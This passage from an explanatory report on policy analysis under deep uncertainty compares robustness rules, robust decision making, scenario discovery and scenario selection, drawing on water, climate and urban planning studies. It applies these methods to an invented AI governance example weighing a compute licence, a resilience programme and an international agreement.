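The average and maximum regret agreed closely throughout. Maximin agreed with them almost as well in four columns but on fewer than half the pairs in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in the worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal, though the other rules could still separate them. Maximin would also rank most AI proposals as equal if nearly all of them scored zero after a collapse.

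How closely two scoring rules agree can depend on the objective being scored. McPhail and colleagues also tried a rule that adds up how far the worse half of a plan's results fall below its median. At Lake Como, using the same 19 policies and 28 scenarios for both objectives, this rule agreed with maximin on 98% of policy pairs for flooding but only 15% for irrigation.

These figures probably make the rules look more compatible than a test with archetypes would. A computer search for good options had already selected the water plans, and the scenarios varied factors such as climate, demand and land use within one model of each system. Testers choose archetypes because they differ in kind, so a proposal that leads in one future will often trail in another, and McPhail and colleagues expect rules to conflict in such cases. They also left Starr's criterion out of these comparisons. A climate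 study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), found that ranking policies by maximum or by average regret led to similar results until 2050, but it cautions that rules based on a minimum standard may change rankings more.

McPhail and colleagues recommend choosing the scoring rule to fit the aim. Counting the futures in which a proposal succeeds suits a fixed requirement, such as keeping a city supplied with water. Regret suits cases where the worry is paying for something that turns out to be unnecessary, and the worst case deserves more attention as failure becomes more serious. For AI, a limit on the chance of mass casualties looks like a fixed requirement, whereas regret is better suited to the cost of safeguards to small companies. Testers should choose the rule before they see the scores, since they could otherwise pick the one that favours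 their preferred proposal.

### Changes that should not matter

Mathematicians have judged these rules by axioms, which are requirements that any sensible rule should meet. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) is an early example. Each of the three rules that use scores in full breaks at least one reasonable requirement, and the invented table shows how.

- **The average changes if a future appears twice.** Suppose the testers split collapse into a war and a pandemic that lead to identical scores. The averages become 4 for the licence, 5 for resilience and 4.2 for the agreement, so resilience wins. TU Delft lists indifference to duplicates among the requirements that every rule meets, but the average plainly does not meet it.
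- **Maximin changes if everyone gets the same bonus.** Suppose foreign aid adds four points to every proposal's collapse score. The worst cases become 3, 3 and 4, and the agreement wins, although the aid has nothing to do with any of the proposals.
- **Regret changes if the list of options changes.** The licence has the smallest maximum regret among the three. Yet if the government compares it with resilience alone, the licence's largest regret is 5 against 4, and it loses. Against the agreement alone, it loses by 3 to 1.

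Anderson and Zachary (2022) warn in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that companies bidding for public projects could exploit the weakness of regret. In the AI example, a supporter of resilience could propose a stockpile of generators and paper records that scores 0, 0, 8 and 0. Nobody would choose it, but it raises the best collapse score from 6 to 8. The largest regrets become 7 for the licence, 6 for resilience and 8 for the agreement, so resilience wins.

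They still see a good reason to prefer regret to maximin. If every option does terribly in one disaster, maximin can make the decision depend on a tiny difference there and give up large gains elsewhere. They tried both rules on random costs between 0 and 1, with three options and two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 with maximin and 0.329 with regret. By calculation, choosing the lowest average cost would give 0.325, the best possible result in that set-up, and choosing blindly would give 0.5. The rules differ little in this test, but real futures are neither random nor known to be equally likely.

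All these rules avoid explicit probabilities, but Anderson and Zachary point out that an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios often replaces them. In the invented table, the licence's worst case and largest regret both come from the collapse future alone. Computer methods that test thousands of futures depend less on any single one, but they make assumptions of their own.

### What the scores cannot carry

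A score of 6 looks like a measurement even when eight people in a workshop quickly compromised on it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls exact predictions that rest on weak foundations "incredible certitude". His examples include "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make contradictory exact predictions from different assumptions, and "conflating science and advocacy", in which they choose assumptions to reach a conclusion they already want. He favours reporting a range when the evidence doesn't support an exact prediction.

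Using ranges would weaken the rankings in the example, because small changes in the scores can produce ties. If the licence scored 0 instead of 1 after a collapse, all three proposals would have a largest regret of 6. If the agreement scored 7 instead of 9 in a transformation, all three would average 4.75. The spacing of the scale also matters. Replacing every score with its square root keeps the scores in the same order but makes the first few points worth more than the last few. The agreement then falls from first to last on the average, and resilience comes first. Any lead that a one-point change can erase should count as a tie.

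A table with one row per proposal also does not show how proposals depend on one another. The licence and the agreement both need working governments and large training runs that inspectors can find, so they fail together after a collapse. The best partner for a proposal may be one that looks mediocre on its own. If we assume, for simplicity, that a pair of measures does as well in each future as the better of the two, the licence and the agreement have a worst case of 1 and an average of 5.75, while the agreement and the resilience programme have a worst case of 5 and an average of 7.

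That simplification fails if measures compete for the same money or depend on each other. A national licence may achieve little if companies can train their models abroad, and an agreement between states may achieve little if none of them has a licensing system to enforce it. Each might deserve a 3 alone and an 8 with the other. No rule can recover the 8 from the separate rows, so testers have to score the package in its own row. Five proposals make 31 possible packages, or 124 cells across four futures, which is too many to score, so testers need to pick out the packages whose measures might plausibly work better together.

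Finally, a proposal can change which future arrives. Anderson and Zachary's analysis assumes that the decision does not affect the scenarios, which is reasonable for a town planning flood defences, since they don't change the weather. But an international agreement on AI might be worth having mainly because it makes an uncontrolled transformation less likely, and a score for how well the agreement works once that transformation is under way leaves out this benefit. GO-Science therefore asks policymakers whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely. The answer belongs in words beside the table, because adding it to the scores would require probabilities that the parties could not agree on.

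## How do robust decision making and exploratory modelling work, and how do they differ from archetypes?

Analysts who use robust decision making (RDM) test a proposal by computer in thousands of futures, whereas people in a workshop can judge it in four in an afternoon. The analysts look for the conditions in which the proposal fails, then revise it and test it again. This requires a model that works out the result in each future. The method comes from RAND, an American policy research institute, and depends on an unusual view of what a computer model is for.

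### Two uses for a model

In RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes distinguished two kinds of modelling that people often confuse. In the first, consolidative modelling, analysts combine the known facts about a system into a single model and treat it "as a surrogate for the actual system". Engineers do this when they simulate a new aircraft, and they can check the simulation against measurements.

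Exploratory modelling suits systems that nobody understands well enough to predict. The analyst guesses at each unknown, runs the model to see what would follow if the guesses were right, then changes the guesses and runs it again. Each run is an experiment on a set of assumptions rather than a prediction, and the analyst never has to decide which set is true.

Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, used an invented story to show the danger of confusing the two. American military chiefs commission a combat simulation meant to include everything that might decide a battle. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the staff can run only a few cases. Critics discover that a small change in one input can reverse the outcome. Repairs take too long, the project collapses, and work starts on its successor.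 Bankes acknowledged this was a worst case but thought most large policy simulations had met at least some of these problems.

The alternative was to build several small models, each for one question, and to add detail only where a rough version showed that it mattered. The runs then serve as evidence for an argument about policy. Suppose the question is whether export controls on chips would slow a rival by two years, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers would get through. If the controls miss that target in every run, including those with no smuggling, the analyst can conclude that they would also miss it in the model's other futures, without estimating the smuggling.

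### The steps of RDM

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) turned this idea into a procedure for decisions whose effects last for decades. Analysts first sort what they know into four categories, labelled X, L, R and M. For a licence for large AI training runs, the entries would look like these.

- X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which decision makers cannot control. One is how fast the computation needed to train a dangerous model will fall.
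- L stands for policy levers, the actions under consideration, such as where to set the compute threshold and how often to revise it.
- R stands for relationships, the account of how levers and uncertainties together produce results. In practice, this is the model.
- M stands for measures, the standards by which people judge the results. Examples are the number of dangerous models that nobody checked and the cost to small companies.

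The computer then pairs each version of the policy with many futures. Lempert and colleagues suggest anything from hundreds to millions of cases. They advise analysts to keep doubtful futures in the set at first, because leaving out a future that matters does more damage than including an impossible one. If a strange case decides the result, analysts can examine it then and discard it if it makes no sense.

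For each case, the analysts calculate the policy's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available policy. They do this separately for each measure, so people with different values can judge the policy by their own standards. They can also divide the regret by the best result, since a $100 shortfall is 50% of a best result of $200 but only 0.01% of $1 million.

A policy with small regret in most futures, on most measures, is a candidate robust choice. A computer then searches for futures in which the policy does badly. The analysts revise the policy to deal with those futures, often by making it adaptive, and repeat the analysis.

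Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on global sustainable development, using a modified version of the Wonderland simulation and four ways of valuing the results. RAND experts stood in for the parties to the debate. Policies that kept to one course, whether carrying on as before or making a crash effort, were not robust. The team settled on a policy that sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts its measures every year to reach them, within limits on cost. The experts then invented surprises that broke with current trends, and the team tested the policy again with these added to the model. The team also described the futures in which the policy would still fail, so that anyone adopting it would know what they were assuming. Lempert and colleagues offered no advice on sustainability, because the analysis lacked the necessary detail and did not involve the real parties to the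 debate.

### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

Scenario discovery reduces a long list of failed runs, say 3,000 out of 10,000, to a short description that is more useful to a minister, such as "the licence fails if training costs fall quickly and reviews are slow". Analysts usually describe the conditions for failure as a box, meaning a range for each of a few variables. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) gives three standards for a good box.

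- Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box.
- Density is the share of cases inside the box that are failures.
- Interpretability is how easy the box is to understand, which usually depends on how many variables it restricts.

Analysts usually find boxes with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every case. At each step, it tries cutting a thin slice from each edge and keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. The method is called "patient" because the slices are thin, so later cuts can make up for a poor one. It stops when the box becomes too small. The analyst then chooses one box from the sequence, and can remove the cases inside it and run the program again to find a second box.

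A small invented model of the licence shows how the two measures pull against each other. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes M times as much computation as the licence threshold allows without a check, and that better methods halve the amount needed every h years. Officials leave the threshold alone for ten years. By then the amount needed has halved 10/h times, so the licence fails if

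M < 2^(10/h).

Let M range from 10 to 1,000, with as many cases between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, and let h range evenly from six months to three years. The licence then fails in 46% of the futures. PRIM would first cut away the longest halving times, because the licence hardly ever fails there. The table compares some of the boxes an analyst might consider.

| Description of the box | Coverage | Density |
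|---|---|---|
| Every future in the model | 100% | 46% |
| Halving time under 2 years | 90% | 70% |
| Halving time under 18 months | 75% | 86% |
| Halving time under 2 years and M under 100 | 59% | 91% |
| Halving time under 1 year | 43% | 100% |

A wide box catches nearly all the failures but also many successes, while a narrow box contains only failures but misses more than half of them. The box with two conditions is denser than the 18-month box, but it covers fewer failures and is harder to remember. An official who wants a warning that rarely misses a failure would choose the two-year box, and one who has to justify an expensive response would prefer a denser box.

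None of these percentages is a probability, because they depend on the ranges the analysts chose. If the analysts let halving times run up to six years instead of three, the licence would fail in about 21% of futures instead of 46%, even though the evidence about AI was the same. Coverage and density would hardly change for the boxes in the table, which is one reason to report the conditions under which a policy fails rather than how often it fails.

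Torres Lahoz and colleagues used the method to ask when more greenery in Copenhagen would fail to reduce people's stress. Greenery was generally associated with lower stress, but it helped less in dense or crowded places and for people with certain personality traits, such as extraversion. Because their model of stress came from an outdoor experiment in Lisbon, the boxes describe when greenery fails in the model, and only measurements in Copenhagen could show whether the same limits hold there.

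Their paper also gives a rule of thumb for how many runs are enough. With n runs and k uncertain variables, n^(1/k) should be at least 1.5 to 3, though the choice is subjective. That means between 58 and about 59,000 runs for ten variables, and between about 3,300 and 3.5 billion for 20. Torres Lahoz and colleagues therefore use the first boxes to direct later runs to where the border between success and failure is still unclear.

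### Signposts and adaptive plans

Once analysts know the conditions in which a policy fails, they can write a response to those conditions into the policy. An adaptive plan specifies in advance which signs to watch for and what to change when they appear. Lempert and colleagues borrow three terms from an earlier RAND method, Assumption-Based Planning. Shaping actions are meant to influence which future arrives, hedging actions limit the damage if a bad one does, and signposts are observations that planners use to decide when to change course.

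The obvious signpost for the licence is the halving time. Each year, officials could estimate how much computation a dangerous model requires and reset the threshold to a tenth of that amount. If their estimates were correct, the licence would fail only if the requirement fell more than tenfold between reviews. In the invented model, that cannot happen with annual reviews, because even a six-month halving time produces only a fourfold fall in a year. With reviews every three years, the licence would fail whenever the halving time was under about 11 months, which happens in 16% of the futures.

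The repair also adds a burden. If the threshold halves every year, it falls to about a thousandth of its starting value in ten years, and many small companies need a licence. A test that measured only unchecked dangerous models would miss this burden, so the choice of measures matters as much as the number of runs.

Maier, Guillaume and colleagues (2016) say in *An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation* that adaptive plans work best when uncertainty is high, the measures are easy to change, and people can make the changes quickly relative to the pace of events. A fixed plan is better if the measures are hard to alter or slow to take effect. These conditions often conflict. For example, a city's future water needs are very uncertain, which favours adapting, but reservoirs are slow to build and hard to alter.

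This conflict is sharper in AI governance. Officials can change a number in a regulation within weeks if the law lets them, but changing a number in a treaty may require the consent of every signatory. A treaty could instead use a formula, so that the limit changes without a new negotiation. That works only if the signatories can agree on how to measure the formula's inputs.

Lempert and colleagues also warn that decision makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices, hoping that time will solve the problem or make it somebody else's. A government that promises to act "if AI becomes dangerous" has no adaptive plan until it has named the sign that would trigger action, the response and the person who must carry it out.

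### How the two approaches compare

Most differences between archetypes and robust decision making (RDM) follow from what testers start with. Testers who use archetypes choose the futures first, then assess how each proposal does in them. Those who use RDM start with a proposal, then look for and describe the futures in which it fails.

| | Archetypes | RDM |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | A handful, each with a story | Hundreds to millions of cases |
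| Cost | Time to write the scenarios, then a workshop | A working model, specialists and computing time |
| Who can take part | Anyone who can follow a description | Anyone can suggest uncertainties and measures, but specialists build the model |
| Transparency | Reasons in plain words, though another group might judge differently | Anyone with the code can repeat the runs, but few people can read it |
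| Data | None strictly needed | A range for each uncertainty and an equation for each relationship |
| Breaks in how the world works | Easy to describe, hard to work through in detail | Present only if somebody has put them into the model |

Lempert and colleagues mainly object that small sets of scenarios are chosen arbitrarily and that scenario planning offers no systematic way to compare policies. They also cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that people prefer stories that turn on one dramatic event to stories in which small changes add up. Participants in an AI workshop will think of a war over Taiwan long before they think of a 16-month halving time combined with a slow review, but only the second would come out of the invented model. Still, Lempert and colleagues consider narratives unmatched at helping people imagine a different world, and a minister is more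 likely to remember a story than a box of parameter values.

Models and workshop judgements can both lack transparency. Bankes complained that large models leave outsiders dependent on a "priesthood" of people who know how they work. A small model avoids much of this problem, and the licence formula above fits on one line, so anyone can object to it. Workshop judgements are easy to understand, but nobody can tell exactly which assumption led the group to mark a cell "modify".

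Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (Burton, Nijsse and Salter, 2025) tests policies in thousands of futures using emulators, which are fast statistical imitations trained on runs of the original model. That model covers electricity supply in 71 regions and 22 technologies. Worldwide, construction times, delays in connecting to the grid and the fall in the value of renewable power as its share rises mattered more than regional price policies. For India, packages that included partial phase-outs were more robust than others, although long lead times still caused problems. It would have been very hard to rank these factors in a workshop, even if participants had listed them all.

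RDM still requires building a model and supplying it with numbers. Energy analysts have decades of data on prices and construction times. Somebody modelling AI licences has only a few years of data on training costs and none on how a licensing authority behaves, so many of the ranges would be guesses. RDM can work with guesses because the analyst doesn't have to decide which one is right, but the equations that connect them still have to be roughly right.

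### What a million runs can leave out

Within its model, RDM covers more ground than a few archetypes. The licence example could include a million combinations of M and h, and adding more uncertainties would produce combinations nobody had thought of. But every one of those million futures has a regulator, a working computer industry and danger that comes only from new training runs.

A societal collapse would look like a success in this model, because training methods would stop improving, the halving time would become very long, and the licence would never fail. The model would leave out the old AI systems still running on generators. A capability plateau in which cheap copies of existing AI systems cause the harm would also look like a success. More runs cannot correct this, because the error is in the model's relationships and the runs vary only the numbers.

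Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, warn that several hundred model runs can look exhaustive even when the model omits the most influential uncertainties. They calculate that if a system has 15 independent uncertainties, each following a bell curve, there is about an even chance that at least one will land in the most extreme 5% of its distribution. A simpler model does not make such surprises less likely, because the uncertainties it omits still exist.

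Leaving a relationship out of a model can greatly change its results. Cai's *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reviews climate models that estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. A standard version has no tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet or the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. When Cai and two colleagues added five that could make one another more likely, the estimate rose nearly eightfold. Varying only the standard model's settings would never have produced a future in which one tipping point helps trigger another.

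Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a robust decision analysis may have to vary the relationships in the model as well as the numbers, and that this is harder to automate. Their remedy was to have experts invent surprises and add them to the model by hand. The futures that differed in kind therefore came from people's imagination, as they do with archetypes.

Maier and colleagues point out that even scenarios written with no fixed framework are limited by their writers' mental models. A model can sometimes overcome this limit, since Bankes found that even simple ones can surprise their creators. RDM therefore covers possible futures more densely, while a good set of archetypes covers a wider range, although a poor set could be both sparser and narrower than RDM.

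### Running several models instead of one

If one model cannot represent every kind of future, analysts can use several that disagree. The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* combines five accounts of population and economic growth, two climate models, two assumptions about when removing carbon from the air becomes feasible, and five accounts of the damage from warming. This gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 model structures.

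For each structure, they found the path for cutting emissions that would be best if that structure were true. They then calculated the regret of each of the 100 paths in each of the 100 structures, for a total of 10,000 pairs. They used probabilities to average over uncertain numbers within each structure, but assigned no probabilities to the structures themselves. They chose the path with the smallest maximum regret across structures.

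That path ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths do so later, including 30% that do so only after 2100. When the researchers instead treated all 100 structures as equally likely and chose the path with the best average result, it reached net zero almost 30 years later. Peak warming under the robust path averaged 2.2°C and never exceeded 2.6°C in any structure, compared with an average of 2.6°C and a maximum of 5°C across all the pairs.

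The two approaches differ because emitting too much carbon causes much more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes caused four times as much regret on average as an equal shortfall, and about 15 times as much in the worst case. The highest regrets came mostly from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth, as it does in only one of the five damage accounts. The result therefore probably depends a good deal on the decision to include that account, much as the collapse column can decide the result of a four-future table.

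The study has other limits. It compared only paths that were each best for one structure, so it could not pick a compromise that was best for none, even though a robust policy may well be a compromise. The paths also never adjust as people learn more. The researchers say tipping points still need to be added. All 100 structures have the same four parts and run to 2300. They differ in how growth, climate and damage work, but none includes a war or government failure that ends climate policy altogether.

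The same design would suit the dispute between Kapoor and colleagues, Davidson, and Lifland and colleagues over what, if anything, will hold AI back. Each view could become a separate model, and a legislator could see how much regret a licence or a pause would cause under each. Burton and colleagues note that models with different structures represent the same decision in different ways and at different scales, so comparing them would take care.

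### A model for each archetype

All three of those AI models would still assume that progress continues and governments function. A combined design instead uses the archetypes to decide which models to build, then runs RDM inside each one.

Lempert and colleagues took a step in this direction by finding settings of the Wonderland model that describe the Global Scenario Group's scenarios, including a breakdown of civilisation. This let them place very different worlds on one map, but a breakdown had to obey the same equations as ordinary growth, with different numbers. In the combined design, each archetype has its own equations. The uncertainties and relationships change from one archetype to the next, but the levers and measures stay the same so that testers can compare the results.

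The table sketches what this might look like for the licence with yearly reviews. It is an illustration, and nobody has run these models.

| Future | What the model has to represent | Condition in which the licence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | Falling computation needs and the regulator's reviews | The need falls more than tenfold between two reviews |
| Capability plateau | Existing models spreading as they become cheaper to run | Most of the harm comes from models that already exist |
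| Societal collapse | Surviving copies, power supplies and missing inspectors | Copies keep running after the inspectors have gone |
| Discontinuous transformation | Each generation of AI shortening the wait for the next | A new generation takes less time than the regulator's response |

The last row shows why separate equations matter. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time for any number of generations is then less than

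6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

In practice, something such as a shortage of computing power would interrupt the series, but an annual review could still come too late for most of it. The yearly signpost that made the licence work under continued scaling is almost useless here, and the regulator would need the power to stop a training run under conditions agreed beforehand. Using a single model and varying only the halving time would have led to a recommendation for more frequent reviews instead.

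Signposts then also show which archetype is arriving. If the halving time lengthens for several years, that points towards a plateau. If it shortens with every generation, officials should switch to the rules they prepared for a transformation. If the project that measures it loses its funding or electricity, that may point towards a collapse.

Testers should avoid pooling results across the models. Suppose they run 9,000 cases of continued scaling and 1,000 of collapse, and the licence fails in a tenth of the first group and all of the second. The pooled failure rate is 19%, but that figure depends on how many runs they chose to do in each model. It is better to report the failing conditions for each archetype separately and then compare proposals with one of the robustness rules.

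Futures that fall between the models are harder to deal with. A war might break out in the middle of a transformation, or a plateau might follow a partial collapse. Testers can write another model for a mixture that seems important, but five models with ten uncertainties each are already a lot of work, and each new model needs defensible equations.

Modelling is also more useful for some archetypes than for others. Under continued scaling, modellers can start from measured trends, and a search through thousands of cases can find combinations that a workshop would miss. For a societal collapse, they would have to invent nearly every number. The most useful result might be that the licence depends on inspectors who are no longer there, which a workshop could establish without running a model.

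## How much does the answer depend on which futures are chosen?

No one can test a proposal against every possible future, so someone has to choose which to include. In the invented comparison of a licence, a resilience programme and an international agreement, dropping the collapse future changed the winner under two of the rules. Water management specialists face the same problem with real rivers and reservoirs, and several teams have measured how much the choice of futures matters.

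### One lake, 300 sets of futures

*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic test. It uses the Lake Problem, a standard exercise about an imaginary town that earns money by releasing phosphorus pollution into a lake. If phosphorus passes a threshold, the damage can become irreversible. The town has to set a pollution limit for each of the next 100 years without knowing the average natural inflow of pollution, how much that inflow varies, how fast the lake cleans itself, how fast phosphorus recycles within it, or how heavily to discount future income.

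The researchers began with 4,611 plans that were among the best for a single reference future. They then built 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures, choosing the futures in three ways that imitate common practice. Uniform sets covered all combinations of the five unknowns evenly. Diverse sets had four widely separated futures with many variants clustered around each, much as climate researchers produce many versions of a few emissions pathways. Targeted sets ran in a line from the worst conditions to the best. The researchers judged every plan by peak phosphorus, economic benefit and reliability (the share of years below the threshold), then applied 11 robustness rules, including the average, maximin and maximum regret.

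A plan's robustness value usually changed by more than 10% when the researchers switched from one type of futures set to another. The clustered sets differed most from the others because they missed whole regions of good or bad performance. The location of the futures mattered more than their number. Economic benefit was less sensitive to the choice of futures than phosphorus and reliability were, because it changes smoothly with conditions, while they can jump when the lake crosses its threshold.

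A robustness value depends on both the plan and the set of futures used to test it. If one team finds that an AI licence works in three futures out of four and another finds that it works in two out of five, they may agree completely about how the licence would perform in any given future and differ only in which futures they chose.

The rankings were much more stable. McPhail and colleagues compared them with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of plans and asks whether two sets of futures put the pair in the same order. If C pairs keep their order, D pairs reverse it and there are no ties, the correlation is

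τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

The correlation between rankings runs from 1 when they are identical to −1 when they are opposite. For most rules and measures it was moderate to high, often close to 1. The exceptions were mainly three rules that depend on the shape of the distribution of results, such as the one that adds up shortfalls below the median. Rankings by best-case reliability were also unstable, because nearly every plan reaches 100% reliability in some favorable future, leaving ties that tiny changes can break.

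A harsher set of futures may lower every plan's score without changing the ranking. When plans are ranked by their average score, the gap between two plans is the average of their gaps in each future. So if one plan scores higher in every future, no choice of futures can reverse their order.

Rank correlation also compares the whole list, whereas a government usually wants to know which plan ranks first. The 4,611 plans form about 10.6 million pairs, so the top plan could change without noticeably affecting τ. McPhail and colleagues believe the same plan would usually rank first, but they caution that their specific results probably apply only to this case and that a smaller set of options might behave differently.

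### When the recommendation does change

In an airport study by Kwakkel and colleagues, the choice of futures reversed the result. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of passenger demand, but the adaptive plan did better when the range was wide. Flexibility usually requires extra resources, so it tends to look wasteful if the futures tested hardly differ. For the same reason, a set of high, middle and low forecasts of AI progress could make a fixed rule look better than an adaptive one.

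Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, searched for robust reservoir management designs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin and found that different groups of climate projections led to different designs. They point out that most robustness measures respond strongly to the futures in which a system does badly, so a few unfavourable projections can largely determine the result. This matters most when decision-makers trust some projections more than others.

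The method used to find good options can increase or reduce how much the choice of futures matters. In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues compared two methods on a possible dam on the upper Adelaide River in northern Australia and on Lake Como in Italy. One method finds the best policies for each future separately, then checks how robust they are. The other searches directly for the policy with the best robustness score. Climate projections for the 2030s served as a set of similar futures, and projections for the 2080s as a diverse set. Each Australian set had 15 futures and each Italian set had nine. The researchers applied six robustness rules.

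The two methods gave much the same results when the futures were similar. With diverse futures, the direct search did much better at keeping enough water behind the Australian dam. At Lake Como it improved flood control and prevented low water levels more reliably, but left downstream users worse off. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to a few extreme futures having too much influence on the search.

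One rule penalises results that fall below a policy's own median, so a policy that does equally badly in every future gets an excellent score. A computer search for the best score on this rule found dam policies that failed to meet demand almost all the time. The definition of robust used for AI proposals guards against this by requiring acceptable performance, but workshop participants who praise a policy measure for doing "about the same in every future" could make the same mistake.

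### Diversity or vulnerability?

Teams that write scenarios as stories usually produce between three and nine, so they need a principle for choosing them. One principle is diversity, which means choosing futures that differ from one another as much as possible. Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, use a formula for it from earlier work by Henrik Carlsen and colleagues. If d is the distance between two futures in a set, measured by their outcomes, the diversity of the set is

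D = (1 − w) × (smallest d) + w × (mean d),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula needs both parts because the mean alone rewards duplicates. Suppose a single outcome runs from 0 to 10. Two futures at 0 and two at 10 have a mean distance of 6.7, compared with 5.6 for four evenly spaced futures. With w at one half, the evenly spaced set scores 4.4 and the duplicates only 3.3.

The other principle is vulnerability, which means choosing futures in which the proposals fail. Scenario discovery works this way. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) point out in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* that people can use it without agreeing on which future is most likely.

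There is some evidence that policies designed using difficult futures perform better. In *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021) designed operating rules for reservoirs in northern California using different subsets of 97 climate scenarios. For each scenario, they calculated how much worse the existing rules would do than rules designed with perfect foresight. New rules designed on the scenarios where this gap was largest did better than the other new rules in both wetter and drier futures, largely because they held back some water during the year.

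But a future in which one proposal fails may not be one in which another fails. If testers choose the futures in which a licence fails and then use them to compare the licence with a resilience programme, the comparison is biased against the licence. Futures chosen this way are useful for repairing one proposal, but a fair comparison must include futures that expose the weak points of every proposal being compared. Choosing only severe futures also leaves out ordinary ones, in which an expensive precaution may turn out to be unnecessary.

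*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combines the two principles in one procedure, in which a computer searches for a small set of scenarios that is varied and exposes weaknesses. The paper applies the procedure to climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi basins in Africa. It introduces the criteria one at a time, which shows how each affects the choice and makes the selection easier to challenge.

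Eker and Kwakkel adapted this approach to the Lake Problem. They ran five random policies through the same 500 futures, which gave 2,500 cases, and kept the 206 in which all four outcomes were in the worse half of their range. They then compared more than 70 million possible groups of four cases by computer and picked the most diverse group. They searched for good policies in each of those four cases and in a standard reference future, then tested the policies in 1,000 futures.

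Searching in four carefully chosen futures produced more varied and generally more robust policies than searching in the reference future alone, but four futures picked at random did about as well. When the researchers scored policies by maximum regret, two of the 37 from the carefully chosen futures and two of the 53 from the random ones were in the better half on all four objectives. Eker and Kwakkel think careful selection may have added little because of the lake model.

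An archetype set is meant to be diverse. It does not satisfy the vulnerability principle, because its users choose the futures before they look at any proposal and so may miss undramatic ways a proposal can fail.

Futures with very different stories can have similar outcomes, so a set of futures may be less diverse than it seems. Steinmann (2024), in *Quantifying Resilience under Deep Uncertainty*, tested this on the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model, in which members of two groups move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Steinmann compared four ways of choosing four futures, using two outcomes: how many residents were satisfied and how many separate neighbourhoods formed.

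| Method | Share of the model's range of outcomes covered |
|---|---|
| Search the model for extreme and varied outcomes | 105% |
| Generic archetypes | nearly 80% |
| Group many runs and take a typical one from each group | about 40% |
| Combine the highest and lowest inputs | under 20% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because the measure slightly overestimates the area between the four futures. Combining extreme inputs did worst, and two of the four futures it produced were almost identical.

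The archetypes covered a wide range, but the model could not produce three of the four under any settings. Without the most clearly impossible one, their coverage fell to about half. Steinmann ranked them last under one way of combining the criteria and joint last under another. However, the winning method was Steinmann's own, designed directly for two of the three criteria in the comparison. The "archetypes" were also just high and low values of the two outcomes, much cruder than Dator's futures. The test is stronger evidence against judging by eye what is possible than against archetypes in general. Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues later published the test as a journal article, *Scenario search* (2025).

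Testers can check how diverse their futures are by treating each one as a point, with the proposals' scores as its coordinates, and measuring the distances between points. In the invented table of three proposals, scaling and collapse are 11.4 apart, but scaling and transformation are only 3.7 apart, the smallest distance of any pair. The three proposals score rather similarly under scaling and transformation, even though those futures feel completely different.

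### Should the futures have probabilities?

Including a future in the set gives it some influence over the result, and people disagree about whether to express that influence as a probability.

Giving every future an equal weight is a strong claim about probability, though some testers favor it because nobody has the data to justify other weights and a fixed rule stops advocates from adjusting the weights until their proposal wins. With four futures, equal weights imply a 25% chance of societal collapse. If the test covers 15 years, that is about 1.9% a year, which would make the chance of a collapse within a century about 85%. Few officials believe this, and Dator gave no data for his claim that the four futures are equally probable in the long run.

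Others would avoid probabilities by choosing the proposal with the best worst case. This makes sense when a bad result is irreversible, because good results in other futures can't make up for it. But the choice then depends on the most extreme future in the set, however unlikely it is. Defenders can reply that testers should include only futures worth preparing for. That is reasonable, but whether a future is worth preparing for depends partly on how likely it is. Engineers may design a power station to withstand a rare earthquake but not a direct hit from an asteroid, partly because they consider the asteroid too unlikely.

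A compromise is to ignore the most extreme results. One rule in the lake study replaces the largest regret with the 90th percentile of regrets, so that the worst tenth of futures cannot determine the answer on their own. This works with 100 futures but not with four, because dropping the worst of four removes a quarter of the test.

Many scenario planners refuse to assign weights to scenarios. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios with planning software, treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. A scenario is plausible if it can happen, so equally plausible scenarios may still differ in probability. Steinmann also argues that scenarios for decision support should rest on "plausibility, not probability", partly because common methods exclude extreme futures that deserve attention. Refusing weights keeps people from dismissing a future simply because it is unlikely,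 and lets them work together when they could never agree on the odds.

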